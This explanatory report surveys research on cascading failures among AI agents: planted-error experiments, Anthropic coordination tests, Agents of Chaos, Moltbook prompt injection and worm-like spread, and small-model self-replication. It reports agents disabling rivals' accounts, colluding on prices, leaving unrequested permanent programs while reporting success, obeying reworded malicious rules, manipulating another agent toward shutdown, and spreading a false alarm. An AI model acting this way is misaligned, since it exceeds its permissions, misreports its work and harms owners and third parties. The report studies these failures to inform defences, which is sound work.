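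The full model tracks four kinds of error. Yu and colleagues tested it on three Qwen models in six arrangements, including voting, debate and a hierarchy. Its predictions of which conditions would react most strongly had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the results, where 1 is a perfect ordering. A simpler method that went straight from the original error to the final answer had a correlation of 0.47. The full model was only slightly better at predicting the size of the reaction, with average errors of 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the simpler method. It would therefore be more useful for finding the most fragile arrangement than for estimating how large the reaction will be.

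The same study compared a shared error with a local one. The average accuracy of the groups fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when every agent that received the shared input got the same factual error, but by only about 2 to 4 points when a single agent got it. Presumably the other agents could often correct or outvote one mistaken agent, but not when they had all read the same error. In these experiments, giving agents the same error did much more harm than letting an error spread from one agent to the others. The largest model was the most accurate to begin with, but its groups still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was shared.

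#### What tips the balance

An error is more likely to fade if the agents that receive it can check it against other information. Jamshidi's agents were writing about topics that the models probably already knew well, whereas the agents in *From Spark to Fire* had an instruction about a data source that they could not check against their general knowledge. In another of Yu's experiments, the researchers gave retrieved evidence to one agent chosen by their model. Accuracy rose by 19 points on average, and token use rose by 16 per cent.

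An agent benefits from having several sources only if it compares them. Anthropic tested this in August 2026 with an agent that had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout sometimes lied, but the reports overlapped enough that the lies could be detected by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85 per cent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent.

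A household agent will receive some claims that are easy to check and others that are hard to check. If another agent reports that a shop closes at six, the household agent can look up the opening hours. If the report is that a neighbour no longer needs the shared car tonight, the household agent may have no way to check except by asking the neighbour. Two more agents repeating that report would add no evidence if both had heard it from the first.

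### Agents with conflicting instructions

The agents in each planted-error team shared a task, but personal agents will often meet others whose owners want something different. In another of its experiments, Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite a program on a shared computer, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at the start. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time.

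The agents soon treated one another's changes as deliberate obstruction. They disabled rival accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Anthropic concluded that a model that is better at carrying out tasks is not necessarily better at coordinating, and may use force sooner.

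This fight resembles the two controllers that kept resetting one thermostat, but it escalated because each agent had enough control over the shared computer to disable the others. A personal agent that can change the heating but can't revoke another agent's access has fewer ways to escalate. Households and device makers can therefore use permissions to prevent the worst version of this conflict, without waiting for models to become more cooperative.

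Agents can also do harm without hostility. Anthropic asked a group of agents to manage jobs for a system with limited capacity, and gave them no other way to coordinate. They began checking the queue up to 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. This resembles the synchronised reaction that could overload a thermostat maker's server, though a single run shows only that it can happen.

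Copies of one model are especially likely to act alike. In a programming exercise, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time chose the same name for their part of the project. Anthropic expects more variety in ordinary use, because agents will have different owners, histories and underlying models. Agents would vary least when many of them receive the same new information at once, such as a price change.

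#### Sharing facts and setting prices

In another experiment, Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision to make, such as whom to hire. Each agent had some facts that the whole group shared and some that only it knew. The shared facts pointed to the wrong choice, and the right one became clear only if the agents pooled the rest. Over 400 trials per model, groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups using the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. More communication would not necessarily help if the agents used it to repeat what they already agreed on.

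In markets, by contrast, agents coordinated easily. Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight selling agents, which all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny. This supports one part of the electricity scenario by Darius and colleagues, in which competing pricing programs keep prices high without an agreement. The game did not include a shortage, a panic or buyers who could switch to a different kind of product.

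Paliskara and colleagues list Magentic Marketplace, Microsoft's 2025 open-source environment for studying markets of AI agents, among the few earlier studies that gave each party its own agent. In their own experiments, published in October 2026, they examined what a group loses when each party has its own agent, compared with letting one agent act for everybody.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

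*Worse Together* covers 77 scenarios in four settings, with up to five models. In each scenario, several people want something from a resource that is too small to satisfy them all. The researchers compared a coordinator, a single agent that receives everyone's requests, with a team in which each person has an agent and the agents can message one another. The teams did worse in all four settings. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5, one of Anthropic's models:

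| Setting and shared resource | Coordinator | Team | What improved the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing an overnight budget for AI use | 64% of the best possible value | 30% | A lead agent that ranks jobs by value |
| Programmers sharing test machines before a deadline | 92% of the best possible value | 81% | An agreed order of priority |
| Patients sharing a full clinic calendar | 84% of urgent cases handled properly | 71% | Explicit booking instructions |
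| Friends sharing a food order or holiday booking | Kept one person's special request about twice as often as the team | | No checkout until the agent has read its messages |

The food order is closest to what household agents already do. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 people shared a cart with a spending limit or had to split the cost of a booking. One person made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the researchers checked whether the final order matched it.

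In 94 to 99 per cent of the completed team runs, either someone had sent the request in time to the agent that paid, or that agent belonged to the person who made the request. But the request appeared in the text that agent was working from in only 47 to 67 per cent of runs, because an agent could finish the order before its waiting messages were added. When the request was in that text, the order met it 56 to 68 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 19 to 36 per cent when it was not.

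The agents also interfered with one another. In about two-thirds to three-quarters of team runs, at least one agent changed the order contrary to the request, for example by adding a dish that someone had declined. Another Claude model judged that Claude agents made unsupported claims about a person in more than half their runs. The researchers did not check its judgements against human ones, and they don't claim that either behaviour caused the poor results.

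#### Which fixes worked

Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed food and travel orders with different fixes. Without a fix, the rerun kept the request in 45.5 per cent of cases for Opus 5 and 30.3 per cent for Sonnet 5, a smaller Claude model. Letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference. Blocking checkout until the agent had read all its messages raised the figures to 73.1 and 62.3 per cent. The figures rose to 78.9 and 72.0 per cent when the platform also attached notes to each item and required the item owner's agent to confirm it.

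A lead agent was much more useful for the overnight computing budget, where the main problem was that nobody set priorities. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66 per cent in teams of 4 to 10 per cent in teams of 16. Adding a lead agent to direct the others and rank jobs by value let the Claude teams beat the coordinator in groups of 4 and 8, but not in groups of 16. The GPT and Qwen models had a different problem, which was that they cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without agreement 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 never did this.

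At the clinic, making room for an urgent patient meant moving someone else's routine appointment. Agents often offered the urgent patient a later date or a place on a waiting list instead. Messages between agents did not necessarily help. Opus 5 teams had a success rate of 81.0 per cent without them and 69.5 per cent with them. Clear instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. The coordinator scored 84.3 per cent without these added instructions, so the results do not show that a team would beat a coordinator that was equally well instructed.

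The checkout rule looks the most practical for consumer agents, because a delivery company can enforce it in its own cart no matter whose agents are adding food. A lead agent is harder to arrange when the agents belong to strangers, since someone has to choose it and the other agents have to follow it. Booking instructions work only if they reach every agent. A clinic could require this for agents that use its calendar, but a neighbourhood could not require it for its residents' agents.

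Studies differ on whether agents work better in groups. *CooperBench* (2026) found that coding agents with a common goal did much worse together than one agent with the same total workload. But in a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, simulated consultancies and software teams of AI agents found solutions that were more effective but less ethical than those of single agents. Those teams gave their agents distinct roles, which may partly explain why the two studies' results differ. Households would gain little overall if a better-organised group of agents got its owners cheaper electricity by shifting the cost to their neighbours.

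### Different models, same mistakes

A company that makes AI agents might have a second AI model check each purchase, or a city might hope that agents from five companies won't all fail at the same time. Both depend on the models making different mistakes.

Suppose two checkers each wrongly approve 10 per cent of bad orders. If their mistakes are independent, both approve only 1 per cent. More generally, with equal error rates p and a correlation of r between their mistakes, the share that gets past both is

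p² + r × p(1 − p)

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. At these correlations, 4.2 and 3.3 per cent of the bad orders in the example would get through, so in both cases the second checker is far less useful than it appears.

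Mixing model families had an even smaller measured benefit in a study by Gorbett and colleagues, who used the internal activity of 15 models to infer whether they judged claims true or false. With one method, both models in a pair accepted 9.8 per cent of the false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9 per cent when they came from different families. With another method, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9 per cent against 8.4 per cent for same-family pairs. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than whether they came from different families.

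Larger panels run into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. With an average correlation r between the errors of k models, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. For nine models and a correlation of 0.391, that comes to 2.18. Adding ever more models with the same correlation could never bring the total above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model 71.8.

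Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, but people disagreed on many of the items, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. People's judgements were also far from independent, but by the same measure they were worth 5.79 independent votes. Forecasting showed a similar gap between models and people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three models on 568 questions, whereas those between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

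#### Why voting cannot rescue the group

Choosing between models cannot help when all of them are wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All the models failed on the same 17 of the 330 problems that every model attempted, or 5.2 per cent. A vote, or a program that picks the best model for each problem, could therefore answer at most 94.8 per cent of these problems correctly. Chen had expected a joint failure rate of about 2.3 per cent, based on correlations between pairs of models. With only 17 such problems, the true rate is uncertain, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

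Voting can also fail when one of the models has the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4 per cent of the multiple-choice questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models. But when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The majority vote scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. A household agent that asked several models whether a contract was safe to sign could therefore get the same wrong answer from most of them.

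Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between more accurate models and between models from the same developer. Chen found that a varied group beats a more uniform one of equal quality, so variety has some value, but it provides much less protection than one might expect from the number of companies.

These measurements cover only answers to questions, and agents can fail in other ways. Two companies' models may misread the same tariff, but if the companies have separate login systems, an outage at one need not affect the other. The shared weaknesses matter most when agents interpret the same misleading information, such as a false report of a power cut. A fixed limit stored on the device can still help in that case because it doesn't rely on a language model.

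### From text on a screen to a street of houses

Household networks differ from these experiments in size, in the people involved and in what connects the agents. Most of the experiments used fewer than 20 agents, though the clinic had up to 52 and one of Anthropic's programming exercises had 80. Testing larger groups is expensive. One run of the main scenarios in *Worse Together* with teams of Opus 5 agents uses about 3.4 billion tokens. With a thousand agents, the number that fail to act or the number of messages that arrive too late could rise or fall, and nobody has a good basis for extrapolating that far.

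Because the errors were planted, the experiments also show only what happens once an error exists, not how often one arises. The risk depends on both. A group in which 90 per cent of errors spread, but one arises only every ten years, may be safer than a group in which 5 per cent spread and a new one arises every day. Estimating how often errors arise would require records from ordinary use.

No owners were present in these experiments to approve a purchase, notice an odd message or switch off an agent. Errors therefore probably spread further than they would among agents that ask before acting, though this matters less for tasks that owners approve in advance.

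For connected devices, the most important omission from these experiments is the physical world. The agents affected one another through messages, files, calendars and prices. Agents that manage car charging could overload a transformer without exchanging any messages, so a filter that checks every message would not prevent it. A closer test would connect agents from several companies to real chargers and thermostats on a simulated grid, then change the electricity price.

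## Field observations of personal agents in open networks

Agents in laboratory experiments usually run for a few hours and interact only with other agents in the same test. A personal agent may keep its memory and accounts for months, and strangers can write to it. In early 2026, researchers observed agents under these conditions in a two-week trial, in which people tried to make six agents misbehave, and on Moltbook, a web forum where agents post and humans are supposed only to read.

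### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects an AI model to email, chat and other tools. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to Discord, a chat service where people and sometimes other agents could message it. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could run commands on their machines without restriction and rewrite their own memory and standing instructions.

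Twenty AI researchers then looked for weaknesses. OpenClaw's security advice is to keep untrusted people from talking to an agent directly, so the trial was riskier than normal use should be. It was designed to identify possible failures, not to measure how often they occur.

An OpenClaw agent can act without receiving a message. A "heartbeat" runs the agent through a checklist, every 30 minutes by default, and the agent can also schedule jobs for particular times. In this trial, people started most of what the agents did. The agents rarely used either feature unless someone told them to, and many scheduled jobs failed until a software upgrade on 10 February.

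#### Faults that nobody planned

One accidental fault came from an ordinary instruction to check email and respond when appropriate. The agent kept answering emails it had already answered because nobody had told it when to stop. Shapira and colleagues needed several days of corrections to get the instruction right, and eventually restricted the agent to unread emails.

That fix works when the other person eventually stops writing, but it would not end an exchange between two agents with the same instruction, since each reply arrives as a new unread email. A limit on the number of replies in one thread would be safer, and an email company could apply it to all agents.

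Another incident looked like this kind of loop. Two agents kept replying to each other until their owner panicked and shut one of them down. It later turned out that a user had been prompting the agents every few messages to write more, so they were not keeping the exchange going by themselves. The owner could not tell this from the stream of messages.

#### Loops that the researchers provoked

The false alarm led the team to try to cause a real loop. A researcher asked an agent called Ash to watch its files until they stopped changing. Ash waited about three minutes, concluded that nothing was changing, and stopped.

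The researcher then set a trap by asking Ash to record the time of each check in the file it was monitoring, so that every check changed the file. Ash started two background programs with no end condition and reported that the job was done. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash listed the likely problems, including wasted resources, but left both programs running.

The researcher had deliberately created the situation, but nobody had asked for permanent programs. Similarly, a household agent asked to monitor the temperature during a cold night could leave behind a program that queries the thermostat maker's server once a second. The program could keep adding to the server's load long after that night, without the owner noticing.

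In a third test, a researcher asked Ash to compare notes with another agent, Flux. Flux saw its own Discord messages, labelled with its user ID, and thought a second copy of itself had written them. It began to publish its own source code so that the two "copies" could compare. Ash noticed the mistake but did not intervene, and Flux resolved the confusion after about six minutes. The researcher started the conversation but had not planned the mix-up. A heating agent could make a more serious version of this mistake if it read its own last setting as the owner's preference and kept adjusting the temperature from there.

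Finally, a researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a further question. Shapira and colleagues reported in the February preprint that the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. On the project's website, they say that it lasted about an hour, until the agents cancelled the scheduled jobs that kept it going. The website links to the chat logs, so the shorter figure is probably a correction. The website's account makes the result much less alarming, because in it the agents ended the loop without their owner.

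#### Instructions that travelled between agents

Other tests examined whether one agent would pass harmful instructions to the rest. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, then added new rules. Ash refused to follow them about half the time, but complied in every case once the researcher had reworded them. It sent emails to try to manipulate Flux into shutting down. It also shared the link with other agents without being told to.

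Sharing the link matters most for cascades. If ten agents had saved it and treated the document as their rules, a single edit could have changed the behaviour of all ten. The link would have spread from agent to agent, as in a cascade, but the edit would have been the common cause of the later harm.

After the two weeks ended, a researcher impersonated Ash's owner, described an invented emergency involving a dangerous person, and told Ash to warn everyone. Ash emailed its whole contact list, contacting at least 52 agents according to the project's log. Several people wrote within minutes to ask about the message. The branching number, R, depends on how many recipients passed the message on.

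The agents also blocked some attacks. One refused to publish a disguised announcement that would have told other agents to send out identifying details and spread a false alarm. Two others rejected an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts, but their reasoning was weak. They checked the claim by asking the Discord account that had supposedly been stolen, then treated each other's agreement as extra confirmation.

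### Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026, and many of its accounts belonged to people's OpenClaw agents. Under the instructions in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), for example, such an agent fetches the 25 newest posts, comments on three that interest it, votes for posts it likes, and follows agents whose posts it has repeatedly voted for.

In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.3 million posts from 40 days and found that agents ignored general advice, such as staying on topic, until it became an explicit step in their checklist. A platform could therefore slow all its agents down by adding one step, but a badly written step could make them all misbehave at once.

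#### How many agents were there?

Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* found only about 17,000 human owners in the site's database, an average of about 88 agents per owner. Nothing limited how many agents someone could register, and people could post while pretending to be agents. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei et al., 2026) found posts and comments from 27,269 agents over nine days.

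The lower figures are more useful for judging how a fault might spread, because an account that never reads or posts cannot pass anything on. If one person runs 88 agents with the same instructions, a mistake in those instructions affects all 88 without spreading from one agent to another.

Wiz also found that anyone could edit any post on the site, because the database lacked a basic access setting. An attacker could have put instructions into popular posts and reached thousands of agents directly, again through a common cause. The same database held private messages in which some agents had shared passwords for other services, so a fault on one small forum could have exposed accounts elsewhere. Moltbook's team fixed the last of the vulnerabilities a little over three hours after Wiz first contacted them.

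### How text can spread like a worm

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next without human help. Text can spread among agents in a similar way. A language model receives both its owner's instructions and a stranger's post as text, and it may treat part of the post as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. If the post tells agents to repeat it and one does, that agent's readers receive the same instruction. Tran (2026), in *Lessons from Moltbook*, points out that this risk is built into such networks because one agent's output is another's input.

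The text spreads only if agents that read it follow it and can repost it. R is the number of agents that read each copy, multiplied by the share that repost it. Zhang and colleagues counted 345,580 comments and 137,485 posts. If agents read 25 posts for every three comments they write, as in the routine above, each post had about 21 readers on average. The text would keep spreading if more than one reader in 21 reposted it.

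Malicious posts received six times as much engagement as normal ones. If they also had six times as many readers, one repost for every 126 readers would be enough to keep an instruction spreading. This estimate is rough, because some agents read without commenting and popular posts stay visible for longer, but it suggests that an instruction could spread even if nearly every agent ignored it.

An agent may also act on the text much later. OpenClaw's background checks, called heartbeats, run in the agent's main session, which also receives the owner's requests. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) warns that material from these checks can enter the agent's memory unnoticed. An agent might read a false claim about electricity prices on Tuesday and change the heating because of it on Friday. Investigators who looked only at the hour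 before the change would miss the cause.

The possible harm depends on what the agent can access. Tran notes that an attacker who hijacks an agent may gain all the permissions its owner has given it. *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the security researcher Simon Willison, who is most concerned about agents that can read private data, take in untrusted content and send messages out. Removing any of these abilities would limit the damage, but a personal agent that handles email needs all three.

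#### How often it was tried

Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam of the Simula research laboratory sampled Moltbook's first three days. Their *RISK ASSESSMENT REPORT Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026) counts 506 prompt injections among 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments, or 2.2 per cent of the sample. One actor was responsible for 61 per cent of the attempts to make agents send commands to the site. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, a student's analysis of a larger collection, reports a rate of about 10 per cent. The two counts cover different material and probably use different definitions, so they don't show that attacks became more common.

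Social engineering may be a greater danger than crude prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues classed 31.9 per cent of the attacks they found as social engineering, which relies on persuasion or deceit, and only 3.7 per cent as prompt injection. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler explains that people had instructed the most prolific manipulators among the agents to behave that way. The counts therefore reflect what people tried to do more than what agents do on their own.

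Researchers at Zenity Labs, a security company, published Moltbook posts linking to a harmless page of their own to test whether agents would respond. Within a week, more than 1,000 separate agent endpoints had visited the page, according to The Decoder. This shows that agents belonging to many different people can act on a stranger's post. The response rate can't be calculated because the number of agents that saw the posts and ignored them is unknown. The experiment ended at the visit, and the researchers did not ask agents to pass anything on.

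These figures don't show a large outbreak of self-spreading text, but they can't rule one out. An outbreak would show up in records of which agent had copied from which, and these figures count only attempts and first responses. Moltbook might have been a poor place for long exchanges, because only 4.1 per cent of the interactions that Zhang and colleagues studied were reciprocal. But a worm can spread without such exchanges, since each agent only has to read the text once and post it once.

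Laboratory demonstrations have had clearer results. Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier study in which prompt injection could put agents into endless loops more than 80 per cent of the time. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes a Palisade Research test in which AI models broke into deliberately vulnerable machines and set up working copies of themselves that could continue the attack. Outside experts were more worried about criminals using such agents than about models spreading on their own.

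### Small models on cheap devices

A worm made of text needs agents that are already running, but a model that copies itself includes its own agent, so it could spread to devices whose owners have never used one. Large models need data centres, where their developers can shut them down. In October 2026, the Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman warned in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that much smaller models might soon be able to copy themselves without one. They were concerned about models that anyone can download and run on poorly secured household devices.

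They tested parts of the process separately. Models are often described by their number of parameters, the adjustable values inside them.

| What Anthropic tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Running a 26-billion-parameter model on 15 Android TV boxes, each costing about $55 | It worked, but produced less than half a token per second. |
| Having a 9-billion-parameter model set up a working AI model on different kinds of hardware | It succeeded on 8 of 9 types. |
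| Having GLM-5.2, a larger model, spread through eight simulated Android devices | It reached all eight in four of five trials. |
| Having models of up to 30 billion parameters complete the whole process | They managed many individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. |

The rest of the warning is a forecast. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and working replicators may be possible soon afterwards. The forecast also assumes that success in a simplified test carries over to real homes.

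Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, objected that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". He noted that the testers' own software launched the programs, which had explicit instructions to spread, and that the target machines needed no password (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). He is right that the experiment did not test whether a model would start spreading unprompted. The missing passwords are a weaker objection, because many real devices are almost as easy to enter. The Kimwolf network of hijacked devices, for example, infected over two million machines, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes, without a model to guide it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*).

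Defenders would have the advantage of speed. At half a token per second, a 300-token reply takes ten minutes. Anthropic expects the number of infected devices to double every few days. If it doubled every three days, one infected device would become two million in about nine weeks, but disconnecting half of the infected devices every three days would stop the growth.

Internet providers might be able to do this, because the model would have to send very large files between devices that rarely communicate. Even two million infected boxes would have only about as much computing power as 40 high-end AI chips, according to Stanciuc. But no single company could switch them all off, and the owner of a TV box that still played films would have little reason to unplug it.

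In one of Anthropic's tests, small models left notes for later copies of themselves, and their success rate at setting up a working model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. Lasting memory that helps an agent do its job could therefore also help a fault spread.

### The AI Village

The AI Village, a project run by the research group AI Digest, provides longer-term evidence of how memory affects agents. It began with four agents working two hours a day. More than a year later it had 27, working eight hours a day on goals such as running online shops and reducing global poverty. The agents share a group chat and documents, and have email. Kozobarich followed the project as an outside observer and described it in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (2026).

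After every 40 actions, a Village agent decides what to add to its memory, and when the memory gets too long, the agent shortens it. Shortening can remove doubts that the agent had recorded. For example, an agent might first note that a shop seems to close at six but that the page may be out of date, and after a few summaries keep only the closing time.

Kozobarich found that agents often caught their mistakes within a session by checking the record of their actions. Once the record was gone and only the conclusion remained, agents in later sessions accepted it as settled. The adoption formula in *From Spark to Fire* uses δ for the rate at which agents drop an error, and in this case δ would fall as the error got older. Other agents could also copy the error into shared documents and base their own decisions on it.

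The Village agents did not use their shared records much, however. They wrote guides for newcomers without telling the newcomers about them, and rediscovered lessons they had already written down. This wastes effort, but it limits how far an error in a document can spread. Better search tools or a checklist that made every agent read the guides would help spread both useful lessons and errors.

### Missing controls, counts and repairs

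Field observation cannot easily establish causes. Ash and Flux, the agents in the looping tests, both used Kimi K2.5. There was no matching test with Claude, so the loops could have come from the model, from OpenClaw or from the way the researchers phrased their requests. The software upgrade halfway through also makes it harder to compare the first week with the second. In the Village, the goals change every few weeks and the number of agents has grown, so a change in behaviour could have many explanations.

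These observations also don't provide reliable rates. Shapira and colleagues did not record every failed attack, and several people tried to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded. Their study shows that the attack is possible, but not whether it works once in five attempts or once in fifty. Moltbook has far more data, but nobody can reliably distinguish agents acting on their own from agents carrying out someone's prank or people posing as agents.

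Muse and Dots are harder to observe than the agents in these field studies. Moltbook's posts were public, while Muse and Dots mostly act in their users' private accounts and run on their companies' servers, so only Meta and OpenAI have the records that would show whether their agents get into loops or pass on instructions from strangers. Muse and Dots also ask before buying anything, which the agents in the field studies generally did not have to do.

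Even those records could miss faults that people fix without reporting them. *Agents of Chaos* mentions the agent that kept answering old emails only in an aside about setting up the system, because the team simply corrected the instruction. An owner at home would probably do the same and tell nobody. Unreported fixes hide both how often faults arise and how easily people stop them. An agent company could recover some of this information by counting how often users pause an agent or change its instructions just after it repeats the same action many times.

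## Scenarios, expert reports and the rules in force

Outsiders cannot see the records of Muse and Dots, so anyone preparing for a large failure has to rely partly on expert judgement. Experts can describe a danger before it happens, which no incident report can do. But their judgement is weaker evidence of how likely the danger is, because almost any chain of events sounds plausible when told one step at a time. It helps to check which of the steps have happened before.

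### The "Great Agentic Cascade" of July 2028

The journalist Gideon Lichfield invented the Great Agentic Cascade for *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025). The security expert Bruce Schneier keeps a copy on his website, where Schneier on Security's *News in the Category "Rewiring Democracy"* lists it as a Bloomberg article of 24 November 2025. In the story, a small bug at one internet company leads to days of chaos, hundreds of deaths and stock market losses of trillions of dollars. Every step has at least a partial precedent, but most also depend on something that nobody has shown:

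| Step in the story | Closest precedent | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| A bug stops a company on which many internet services depend. | Amazon's outage of October 2025 | Nothing |
| Other companies' AI agents start servers at rival cloud firms. | During that outage, Amazon's software automatically moved traffic away from entire locations. | That many companies would let agents do this unasked, and keep usable copies of their data with a rival |
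| The rivals' agents mistake the rush for an attack, lock out new customers and slow down existing ones. | Amazon's health checks removed healthy machines. | That several rivals would make the same mistake and fail to correct it quickly |
| Companies switch to their own servers. Electricity demand jumps, and the utilities' agents impose rolling blackouts. | Automatic equipment cut off British customers in August 2019, after two power sources disconnected. | That servers could cause such a jump, and that utilities would let AI agents order blackouts |
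| Millions of driverless cars pull over and block ambulances. | San Francisco, December 2025 | The scale, since San Francisco involved 829 cars |
| Millions of small investors' agents throw the markets into chaos. | The flash crash of 2010 | That these agents would trade without asking, and could still reach the market |

Later events best support the step about driverless cars. Less than four weeks after the article appeared, stalled robotaxis in San Francisco delayed an ambulance, though the cause was a power cut rather than a cloud failure.

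The blackout is the least convincing step. Moving work from a cloud company to a firm's own servers mostly shifts electricity demand to those servers, because demand falls at the data centres that lose the work. If each server drew an extra 500 watts when it took over, about 3.6 million servers would have to take over almost at once to match the sudden loss of 1,800 MW that Britain's grid operator plans for.

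The stock market step has a different weakness, since small investors' agents would need working trading platforms while cloud companies are turning customers away and the power is failing. Consumer agents also enter the scenario only at this step. Agents belonging to companies and utilities cause the earlier damage, so most of the scenario concerns business automation.

If each of the five steps after the bug had a 50% chance of following the previous one, about one in 32 such bugs would lead to the whole sequence. This figure is only illustrative and covers only this route. A fault could spread in many other ways, so flaws in one scenario do not show that cascades are unlikely. Lichfield expects experts to dispute his details, and says his point is that agents make the world less predictable. The scenario supports that modest claim reasonably well, but it is poor evidence that a cascade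 would cause days of chaos or hundreds of deaths.

### How four expert reports built their lists

Expert reports usually list the ways groups of agents can fail, rather than telling a single story. The broadest list comes from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may fail to work together (miscoordination), agents with different goals may fight (conflict), and agents that ought to compete may cooperate instead (collusion), as when sellers keep prices high. The report also lists seven conditions that make such failures more likely, including private information, feedback loops and small changes in which agents are connected.

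Its examples come from real events, earlier research and a few new experiments. It has 44 authors, but it says that they don't all endorse every claim.

At Fraunhofer FOKUS, Darius and colleagues collected risks from published work and then wrote two detailed scenarios to look for more. One is the smart-grid scenario with its rising electricity price. In the other, agents in a welfare system come to score people implicitly, although nobody set up a scoring scheme. This method can find risks that have no precedent, but the results depend on which scenarios the writers think of. A written scenario can only illustrate an outcome, so *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) goes too far when it describes these two as "demonstrating" that interaction produces outcomes nobody could predict from the individual agents.

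The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote the other two reports. The main point of *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) is that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The report describes six ways in which agents inside one organisation can fail together. For example, agents built on similar models may all mishandle the same input, or may lead one another to a false consensus. The report explains how to study the likelihood of these failures, starting with simulations and moving gradually to real use. It does not cover their severity, which depends on what the organisation uses the agents for.

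A year later the Australian government published a sequel, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which covers agents that deal with other organisations' agents. The institute drew on published research and on interviews at companies such as online marketplaces, insurers and banks. The report also identifies who can prevent each failure, which makes it the most practical of the four.

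All four reports conclude that testing agents one at a time is not enough, but they are not independent opinions. The same institute wrote two of them, Darius and colleagues call the Cooperative AI Foundation's report the closest to their own, and the Australian sequel also cites that report. The four share much of their evidence, including the flash crash. The laboratory experiments that compared teams with single agents support the conclusion better than the agreement among the reports does.

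Hammond and colleagues say researchers still need new methods to find out how likely and how severe these failures are. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) suggest measurements such as the time an error takes to reach half the agents in a group. They describe their list of risks as conceptual and preliminary, and leave experiments for later.

### When nobody governs all the agents

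In the 2026 report, Reid and colleagues divide systems into three tiers according to the least amount of common control between any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. If ten thousand Muse agents overloaded one another with messages, Meta could pause them all. Under federated governance, several organisations follow agreed rules. DoorDash could require every agent that uses its group cart to read its messages before checking out, whichever company made the agent. In open environments, nobody has authority over all the agents. A Muse agent and a Dot might arrange a dinner by email, or agents from five companies might charge cars from one transformer.

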